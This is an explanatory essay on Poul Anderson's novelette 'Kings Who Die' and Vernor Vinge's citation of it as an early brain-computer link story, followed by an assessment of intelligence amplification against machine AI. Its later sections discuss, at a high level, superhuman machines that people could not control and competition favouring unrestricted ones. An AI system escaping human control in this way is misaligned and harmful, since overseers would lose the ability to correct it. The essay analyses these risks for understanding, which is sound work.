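# Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) and Vernor Vinge's citation of it on intelligence amplification

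## The story: a captured spaceman, altered minds and war

The magazine *If* published "Kings Who Die", a science fiction novelette by the American writer Poul Anderson, in March 1962. It follows a spaceman captured by the enemy during an interplanetary war, and its plot involves cyborgs and mind control. Vernor Vinge cited it in "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), an essay about what happens once something more intelligent than humans exists.

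Anderson (1926–2001) earned a physics degree from the University of Minnesota in 1948 and had a long career writing science fiction and a good deal of fantasy. He also knew Scandinavian languages and literature well, and according to SF Encyclopedia's *Anderson, Poul*, this knowledge and his scientific literacy enriched each other. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction.

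Vinge used the term *intelligence amplification*, or IA, for reaching superhuman intelligence by extending human minds with computers and networks rather than building a separate machine mind. A *direct brain-computer interface* passes signals between a nervous system and a computer without using the senses, speech or hands, so typing a question and reading the answer off a screen doesn't count. *The Singularity*, in Vinge's use, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence exists and earlier models of the future stop working.

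### Publication

The issue of *If* that carried "Kings Who Die" was a 132-page digest priced at 35 cents, and its cover illustrates the story. The magazine's average paid circulation the year before was 56,000, according to the catalogue entry in Author Wars' *If, March 1962*. Judith Merril picked the story for her yearly anthology, *The 8th Annual of the Year's Best S-F*, which Simon & Schuster published in 1963 and Dell reissued in paperback in 1964. Macmillan published Anderson's collection *Seven Conquests* on March 31, 1969, according to Black Gate's *The Epic Science Fiction & Fantasy of Poul Anderson, Part Two*. The collection opens with "Kings Who Die", which takes up about thirty pages.

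Author Wars' *Kings Who Die* also lists a 1975 anthology, *The Science Fiction Roll of Honor*, among the story's printings. Joseph Olander, Martin Harry Greenberg and Frederik Pohl edited *Worlds of If*, a retrospective of the magazine, which Bluejay Books published in 1986 with a memoir by Anderson about the story. Vinge could therefore have come across the story without a collection of old magazines, since it had been in and out of print, in hardcover and paperback, for most of the time between its first appearance and his essay.

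### A collection about war

All seven stories in *Seven Conquests* concern war, and Anderson wrote a foreword explaining why. The reviewer at At Boundary's Edge, a science fiction blog, paraphrases him as saying that war is horrible, and a flaw for which humanity has no remedy, but that it is sometimes necessary, and that people have to give it some thought until everyone agrees on peace. The book's synopsis at Worlds Without End, an online guide to science fiction, is slightly more hopeful. According to it, no government has yet found any protection against war except the ability to fight one, but abolishing war is still possible, and the task falls to warriors.

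A third version of Anderson's view appears in a short blog review, *Seven Fables about War* (2020). The review describes the collection's thesis as the view that war is behaviour specific to the human species, "or at any rate inevitable" once people had built societies around cities. The second claim is much weaker. No political arrangement could remove an inborn impulse to war, but war that began with cities could in principle end, though people are unlikely to give up cities.

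According to the synopsis, people soon turn every new capability they gain against their enemies. By that reasoning, armies would quickly adopt a direct link between a brain and a computer, whatever its inventors intended.

### The soldier, the machinery and the mind control

The novelette follows one soldier and tells part of his story in flashback. According to the reviewer at At Boundary's Edge, Anderson first outlines the conflict, then gives a more personal account of how and why the soldiers fight. The reviewer also notes two familiar science fiction devices, mind control and cyborgs (people with machinery built into their bodies).

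The two devices can do different things to a person. A link to a computer could extend what someone can remember, calculate or perceive. Conditioning, which here means control of a person's loyalties or actions by psychological or technical means, may leave those abilities unchanged and determine only how the person uses them. Only the link is relevant to intelligence amplification. Still, an army would have an obvious motive for using both on the same man, since a soldier with greater abilities is also a greater danger to his own side if he changes his mind.

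The reviewer thinks both devices serve one theme, that war dehumanises the soldiers who fight it. Propaganda makes killing easier by helping soldiers see the enemy as something other than human. But an army can also dehumanise its own people, and the reviewer thinks reducing them to mindless tools of the state "carries its own dangers".

This is hard to dispute as an account of the mind control, because a soldier whose loyalties someone else has fixed is fairly literally a tool. It is less obviously true of the cyborgs. A machine part does not by itself take away a soldier's judgement, and one that helped him think would, if anything, give him more of it. The reviewer does not describe how the machinery helps or harms the person who carries it, so the review is decent evidence that Anderson put cyborgs into a story about dehumanised soldiers, but weak evidence that he thought a link to a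 computer must dehumanise. That difference matters for Vinge, who was interested in what such a link could add to a mind.

### The hero myth and the title

*Seven Fables about War* gives a quite different reading in a single sentence, which says that the story "meditates on" Joseph Campbell's work on the hero. Campbell, an American scholar of mythology, argued in *The Hero with a Thousand Faces* (1949) that myths from many cultures share one plot. A hero leaves the ordinary world, goes through ordeals in a strange one, and comes back with something of value to his people. A captured spaceman fits the first half of this plot, but so do many other prisoners in fiction, and the blogger cites no detail from the story to support the reading.

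The title gives the idea some support. Campbell drew on James Frazer's *The Golden Bough*, a study of myth and ritual that made famous the sacred king, whose people kill him to keep the land fertile. If Anderson had that figure in mind, and a writer so well read in myth could hardly have missed it, the kings are probably the soldiers, who die so that the people at home can go on living. This is a guess based on the title and one blogger's remark. If it is right, the two readings are closer than they first appear. Frazer's king receives every honour, but his people value him for what his death will do for them, which makes him as much an instrument as the conditioned soldier. Neither reviewer reveals the ending, where a story built on Campbell's plot would have to show whether the hero comes home and what he brings with him.

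## What Vinge wrote and why he cited the story

Vinge presented his essay at VISION-21, a symposium that the NASA Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. The organisers wanted speculative, long-range ideas, which NASA's usual work on near-term hardware left little room for. According to the foreword of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), they chose keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two different fields. Vinge's second field was science fiction, which partly explains why a paper in a NASA conference volume cites a novelette from *If*.

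NASA's catalogue entry, *Vision 21* (1993), describes the event as an attempt to encourage thinking about the technologies that space exploration will need "over the next thousand years". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

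### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come about in four ways:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- A large computer network, together with the people who use it, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that it is reasonable to call the users superhumanly intelligent.
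- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

All but the biological route depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement. He expected runaway progress to follow, and argued for this by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try things out in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals. It could also create still more intelligent minds, in less time than its own creation took.

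Vinge did not think a ban would prevent this. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a government forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first.

Vinge noted that when people talk about creating superhuman intelligence, they usually have an AI project in mind. He discussed the routes through networks and interfaces in a separate section and called them intelligence amplification (IA). He counted any improvement in people's ability to find information or pass it on as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, many engineers were working on IA without knowing it, and a wire into the brain was only an extreme form of the same work.

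### The sentence that cites Anderson

Vinge cites Anderson late, after listing projects that an ordinary computer science department could take on. The citation comes in his discussion of systems that combine machines with living tissue, in which biology would supply whatever engineers do not yet understand well enough to build. Vinge writes, "A long-time dream of science-fiction has been direct brain to computer interfaces", and cites Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (reference 2) and his own story "Bookworm, Run!" (reference 28).

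The story has a low number because the source list is alphabetical and only Hannes Alfvén comes before Anderson. The entry gives the issue of *If*, the page numbers (8 to 36) and the reprint in *Seven Conquests*. Vinge called the list "Annotated Sources", but he added no comment on Anderson. He did comment on some other entries. For example, he recommended a critique of John Searle's argument against machine minds and asked for help in tracing a remark by the mathematician I. J. Good.

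The citation supports a claim about literary history, that science fiction writers had imagined a direct brain-computer interface by the early 1960s. The story is not evidence that such a link would work or make anyone more intelligent, and Vinge did not use it that way. In the next sentence he turns to "concrete work" and cites an engineering paper about electrodes that record from and stimulate peripheral nerves.

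The reference still gives Vinge's claim a little support. He was describing a long-time dream of science fiction, and if he had cited only "Bookworm, Run!", his evidence would have been a single story of his own. Anderson's story adds an example by another writer from four years earlier.

The idea was also familiar to this audience, so Vinge did not need Anderson to explain what a brain link was. The roboticist Hans Moravec, another keynote speaker, contributed a paper in which people first control distant robots by wearing a harness, then discard it once neurobiologists know enough to connect sensory and motor nerves directly to electronics.

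### "Bookworm, Run!"

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). *If* published "Kings Who Die" the same year. *Analog* published Vinge's story in March 1966. The story's hero is a chimpanzee, the first experimental subject, who gains human intelligence through a link to a computer.

In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled that he had originally plotted a story with a human hero, in which scientists would naturally try their "IQ amplifier" on chimpanzees first. When he described it to his younger sister, she said it sounded pretty dull apart from the chimpanzee, and he decided she had a point. He reasoned that the chimpanzee story had an obvious ending, and that once it had made him famous he could write "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*,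 also liked the chimpanzee.

His sister's taste may not have been the only reason. A writer can describe a chimpanzee's rise to human intelligence because writer and reader both know what human intelligence is like, but neither knows what it would be like for a person to rise as far again. In the 1993 essay, Vinge described much the same difficulty across the whole field, with writers of "hard" science fiction (the kind that tries to get the technology right) feeling "an opaque wall across the future". Anderson's cyborgs are people, so in this respect his story is closer to the one Vinge put off than to the one Vinge wrote.

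It is unclear whether Vinge had read "Kings Who Die" by then. The dates are too close to settle it, and he instead credited Randall Garrett's "Damned If You Don't" for the part of his plot in which a new invention ruins the power companies.

### Later versions and the 2005 talks

While guest-editing an issue of *Whole Earth Review*, Stewart Brand asked Vinge for a piece on the Singularity, and Vinge sent a revised version of the symposium paper. In his introduction, Brand wrote approvingly that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction. Nine of the thirty numbered sources in the NASA version are works of fiction.

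In the revised magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge kept the sentence about science fiction's long-time dream but dropped both reference numbers. He moved "Kings Who Die" to a list at the end called "Other Sources", where the entry no longer mentions the reprint in *Seven Conquests*. He was probably just trimming references for a general magazine, since he also took the other stories out of the main text and moved the engineering paper on nerve electrodes to the same list.

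Ten years later he annotated the essay, and a 2013 anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted it with his comments. In that version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added a note to Anderson's entry: "The earliest story I know about intelligence amplification via computer/brain linkage." He described "Bookworm, Run!" only as an early story on the subject.

This note is the closest Vinge came to giving a reason for citing the story. In it he claims more than in his 1993 sentence, because he says that Anderson's link amplifies intelligence. A direct interface doesn't necessarily do that. For example, an artificial hand controlled by signals from the wearer's nerves has a direct interface but doesn't make the wearer more intelligent. The reviewers of *Seven Conquests* leave open whether Anderson's link amplifies intelligence.

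Vinge claimed only that he knew of no earlier story, and an earlier one may well exist. His claim is at least plausible, because a story about a stronger mind would have been unusual in 1962. Cyborgs had been common in science fiction for almost four decades by then, as *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* points out, but writers had used them to give a character a stronger body or to raise doubts about identity.

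He mentioned Anderson again in two talks in 2005. In April, at a conference of the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) listed several ways the Singularity might arrive and named a few works for some of them. One was that IA might occur as "the radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interfaces, for which he named "Kings Who Die" and "Bookworm, Run!". On this view, a brain link is the last step in a long effort to bring people and computers closer together, rather than a separate invention.

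He used the same heading and the same two stories that September at Accelerating Change, a conference about the future of technology. By then Vinge (2005) had added a biological branch of IA, with two more of his own stories as examples. His reference list repeated the note about the earliest story he knew. Over twelve years, he paired Anderson's story with his own three times, each time while discussing links between brains and computers.

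### The device or the war

The war in Anderson's story would illustrate several points in Vinge's essay fairly well, though that doesn't show that he also had the war in mind when he cited the story. Vinge expected military competition to help drive the technology forward. He reported a reviewer's worry that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and he thought that evolution had left humans inclined to see competition as deadly. A reader who knows the story may take the citation as a hint about what people would do with amplified minds.

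The evidence is mostly against this. When Vinge cited a story for what happens in it, he said what happens. In the 1993 paper he cited Greg Bear's "Blood Music" for a transformation of the world that takes only hours, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* for laws against building thinking machines. He cited Larry Niven's "The Ethics of Madness" for what becomes of a mind that lives for thousands of years without growing, and Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* for a nightmare version of the Internet and all mankind waking up together. He cited Anderson's story to show that an idea existed, in half a sentence that also cites another story.

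Vinge also left Anderson out of the passages where a war story would have fitted. The remark about military advantage comes just after the reference to *Dune* and has no citation. The passage on the sinister elite relies on the reviewer and on Swanwick. In comments added in 2003, Vinge described an arms race between two states with rival "manhattan projects" for superhuman power as perhaps the most nightmarish way for the Singularity to arrive. He cited "Blood Music" there for the speed of the change, but no story for the arms race. Of everything he wrote about Anderson, the September 2005 slides come closest to linking the story with military research. In that talk he listed "Kings Who Die" as an IA story and warned that nobody could ban secret military research on IA, but he did not connect the two.

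Vinge wrote in 1993 that "recognition of the cataclysm spread" through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and he gave four references in order of date: "Bookworm, Run!", Alfvén's *The End of Man?*, a short piece of his own from *Omni* in 1983, and "Blood Music". He did not include Anderson's 1962 story, which could have come first. The reason is unclear, but the likeliest explanation is that Vinge did not think Anderson had concluded that brain links would end the human era, even though he had put one in a war story.

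Vinge's inclusion of "Bookworm, Run!" in the list is a little odd, since its chimpanzee only reaches human intelligence. Perhaps he was crediting himself for the story he had meant to write next. The list has only four references, half of them to his own work, so the omission matters less than the note he later wrote on Anderson's entry.

Vinge very probably cited "Kings Who Die" as the oldest precedent he knew for the device. This is an inference from where he put the reference in 1993 and from a note he seems to have written ten years later, but the two agree. The citation is little evidence of what he thought of the story. He remembered it for decades and almost certainly noticed that it was about a war, so the war may have influenced his worries about arms races even if he never cited the story for them.

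## Is amplifying human minds easier or safer than building machine minds?

Vinge thought IA was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of his discussion he could not say that it was. He gave three reasons why it should be easier: evolution has already done the hardest work, better access to information already amplifies intelligence, and a useful link to the brain needn't carry much information. The second and third reasons have held up fairly well since 1993, but machine intelligence has advanced much faster than implanted links.

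### What evolution has already solved

Evolution has already produced a mind that sees, learns, plans and talks, so an engineer who extends it starts with something that works. Vinge argued that an AI engineer has to figure out what humans really are and then build a machine that is all of that. He offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural. Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an add-on to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that mutual dependence between organisms drives evolution. These precedents make it a little more plausible that a new kind of mind could grow out of an old one, but they don't indicate whether engineers can amplify human minds sooner than they can build machine minds.

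The argument was stronger in 1993, when experts disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. IA seemed to avoid the problem by using the brain itself.

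But AI engineers did not need a theory of what humans are. Current AI systems learn their abilities from huge amounts of text and other data, and the people who build them understand the results rather poorly. Extending a brain from the inside probably takes more understanding, because the new part has to work with an evolved brain that has no documentation. Vinge partly conceded this when he wrote that a fast link through the optic nerve would require knowing the fine-scale architecture of vision.

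### Amplification without surgery

Most of the projects that Vinge recommended under the heading of IA involve no contact with the brain at all:

- Programs that let people apply their intuition to optimisation problems usually left to machines.
- A closer partnership between artists and graphics software.
- Chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers.
- Access to computers and networks away from a desk.
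- Decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as well as the reverse.
- Local networks that make a team more effective than its members.
- The Internet as a combined human and machine tool.

Vinge thought the Internet was moving fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else on his list. Smartphones have since made the Internet accessible away from a desk. If better access to information counts as IA, IA has been a huge success. But this is a low bar, because a person who can look anything up is better informed and may not reason any better.

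The chess proposal is a cleaner test. Programs could already beat almost all humans in 1993, and Vinge wanted to know whether a person could use one to play better than the program alone. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have cancelled much of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs running three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines. Their competitors included grandmasters with computers of their own.

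For some years, then, Vinge was right, and a good team could beat a program playing alone. As the programs improved, people had less to add. Correspondence chess players may consult programs for days over a single move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

Other kinds of work show a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People working with AI did better on average than people working alone, which is amplification in Vinge's sense. But the teams did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to do better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human, and worse when it was the AI. If that holds for newer systems, adding a person will help on fewer and fewer tasks as AI improves.

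Andrew Bean and colleagues reported an extreme case in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. In one respect this supports Vinge, who thought interfaces deserved as much attention as AI. But participants often left out details that the model needed, and they would not have known which details mattered even with a faster connection.

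### How much a brain link has to carry

Vinge thought direct links into the brain might be feasible if they carried little information per second. People learn flexibly, so the electrodes might not have to reach precisely chosen neurons. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might allow about 1 megabit per second.

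A one-megabyte book is 8 million bits, so it would take about 22 hours to transfer at 100 bits per second and 8 seconds at 1 megabit per second. Someone reading 250 words a minute would finish the same book in about 11 hours. Compressing the file would speed up the slow link several times over, but it would still be in the same range as ordinary reading, so only the fast link looks like a way to become superhuman.

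A link through the optic nerve is also much harder to build. Vinge said it would need an enormous web of electrodes, placed "with exquisite precision". The nerve also already carries sight, so a person who received books through it would presumably have to give up some vision. Adding a new channel to the brain's existing paths would avoid that, but Vinge thought this "vastly more intractable" and was sure that pushing a grid of receivers into a brain would not work. No region of an adult brain has developed with such a channel and learned to interpret it.

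This led him to embryos, because a brain that formed with the grid already in place might organise itself around the new input, as it does around the eyes and ears. He proposed animal experiments. He expected no IA success in the first years, but thought they might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". So the most ambitious project on his list would not help any adult alive, and it returned him to something like the chimpanzee of "Bookworm, Run!".

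### Bostrom's objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to come into wide use as enhancements any time soon. Implanting electrodes risks infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and the electrodes can shift. A severely disabled patient may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit. Bostrom thought people could get most of the likely benefits more cheaply and safely by using their eyes and hands to work with a computer outside the body.

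His deeper objection is that more input would do little for thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which means almost all of the brain. The human retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second, ten times Vinge's figure for the optic nerve, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to making sense of them. At that rate the one-megabyte book would pass through in 0.8 seconds, but nobody can read a book that fast. Bostrom pointed out that a prosthesis for the whole brain would be a human-level AI, and there would be no reason to put it inside a skull.

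This is a strong argument against faster input. It is weaker against faster output, since people take in millions of bits per second through their eyes but can express only a tiny fraction of that in speech or typing. A link that let someone question a computer by thought could help without changing the visual cortex. How much it would help is unclear, because working out what to ask often takes longer than asking it. Bostrom's argument also allows for a period when engineers can imitate some parts of the brain but not others, and a hybrid might then outperform either a person or a machine alone.

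The medical evidence still favours Bostrom. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed devices that penetrate the cortex, lie on its surface or sit in the brain's veins. The patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, long-term monitoring was incomplete, and Tu advised against treating any of these designs as generally safe. Bostrom also cited a study of Parkinson's patients whose verbal memory and attention declined after they received deep brain implants. Those implants stimulate tissue, so the study is weak evidence about speech implants, which mainly record from it. The study is more relevant to amplification, because delivering information to the brain requires stimulating it somehow.

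### What implants do now

Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with the paralysing disease ALS, has used a speech implant for nearly two years. Electrodes record the signals his brain produces when he tries to speak, and software turns them into words. He has communicated more than 1.9 million words at an average of about 56 words per minute, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that his speech through the implant is 99% accurate and that he works full time.

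Another system decodes about 62 words per minute from a vocabulary of 125,000. If every word were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 125,000), which gives roughly 18 bits per second. The true figure is lower because words in a sentence are partly predictable. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has reported a record 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*). These numbers are only roughly comparable because laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, but both are less than a fifth of the 100 bits per second that Vinge considered low.

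He was therefore more right than he knew about how little bandwidth a patient needs. By the same generous count, speech at 150 words per minute carries only about 42 bits per second. Harrell's implant has transformed his life even though it is much slower than ordinary speech, but a healthy person would gain nothing by communicating more slowly than they can talk. Neuralink says its cursor record is higher than most people without motor impairments achieve, which is arguably a small enhancement, but only compared with using a mouse.

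Paradromics says it is designing its implants to "restore and enhance human capabilities". In September 2026 it announced that its first participant, who has motor neuron disease, had used one to talk to her grandchildren by phone. The implant restored a lost ability. None of these systems gives its user a better memory or a new way to reason.

Vinge expected the user's brain to do much of the adapting, but software now does much of it. The signals from individual neurons drift, so a decoder that works today makes more mistakes next week. Antipov says Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some decoders then lasted weeks instead of days, and some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. This fits Vinge's prediction that advances in AI would often have uses in intelligence amplification.

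Over the same period, AI has gone from beating most people at chess to writing software and proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Implants have let some paralysed people communicate, though more slowly than normal speech. On the evidence so far, Vinge was wrong that IA would be easier than AI, at least if IA means a direct link to the brain.

### Why Vinge could not call IA safer

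Vinge hoped intelligence amplification would be safer because it would let people take part in the change. But he was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

One obstacle to amplifying human minds was the "sinister elite" that Vinge's reviewer feared it would create. Amplified people would still have an evolved readiness for deadly competition, even though losers today can often copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. A mind built from scratch would not inherit this readiness and might be "a much more benign entity".

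Vinge said only that a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an amplified human one. A machine without evolved aggression could still be indifferent to people, and Vinge did not expect people to be able to control one. He thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. The same pressure would work against anyone trying to build a benign mind from nothing. Today's AI systems aren't really built from nothing, since they learn from human writing, which records a great deal of deadly competition.

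Vinge argues that a ban merely lets someone else develop the technology first. If he is right, both approaches are more dangerous. His argument has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to make them. On the other hand, nobody is known to have cloned a human being, though a clone would be of little use to an army. Bans probably work least well where the advantage is large and the work is easy to hide, and a few operations in a military hospital would be easier to hide than a giant data centre.

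Vinge returned to the subject in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he said his friend Mike Gannis had a good case for fearing IA. Gannis thought humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", and joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the danger and suggested that, to reduce it, society should encourage public research on IA and as many people as possible should benefit from it. He thought humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

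In the same talk, Vinge said he feared a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman intelligence might take less than 100 hours, and hoped for a soft one lasting years. His best argument for IA was that it could help researchers keep up with events and keep some control over them, though it might not slow the transition. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, added that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it arrived abruptly, but that it could also come gradually. He liked the writer David Brin's picture of a computer serving as an extra layer of the brain, with the organic part still supplying desires and goals.

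Brin's picture is a good reply to the chess results, because a person who adds nothing to the calculation may still decide what it is for. Bostrom's survey of the routes to superintelligence is compatible with this. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter, most routes probably end in machine superintelligence, but which one people take "might matter a lot".

The argument that amplification is safer depends on the argument that it is easier. Amplified people can supervise machine minds only if they keep up with them, and implants are nowhere near making that possible. Vinge said in 2010 that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. Ordinary software is a more practical way to amplify people because it is already widely used and requires no surgery, but people who rely on one AI to understand what another is doing still have to trust the first one.

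### What Anderson's war adds

Vinge never connected the war in "Kings Who Die" with any of these arguments, but the setting illustrates a few of them and exposes a gap in Bostrom's. Bostrom assumes that a healthy person is free to refuse risky surgery. An army at war can order soldiers to have it, and may accept risks to them that no hospital would accept for a volunteer, so the first healthy people with brain links could well be soldiers.

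The conditioned soldier also complicates the idea of a sinister elite. Vinge's reviewer worried about what amplified people would do to everyone else. But if an army amplifies a man and also controls his loyalties, the people to fear are the ones giving him orders. Vinge came close to this idea elsewhere in the essay, when he imagined human-like minds working inside larger machines with a "dedication" that would put them in a mental hospital today. He was describing what superhuman minds might do with lesser ones, but human commanders would have reasons to want the same dedication from their soldiers.

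War also weakens the case for building a mind from scratch. Such a mind might start without the human readiness for deadly competition, but an army would be building it to win a war.
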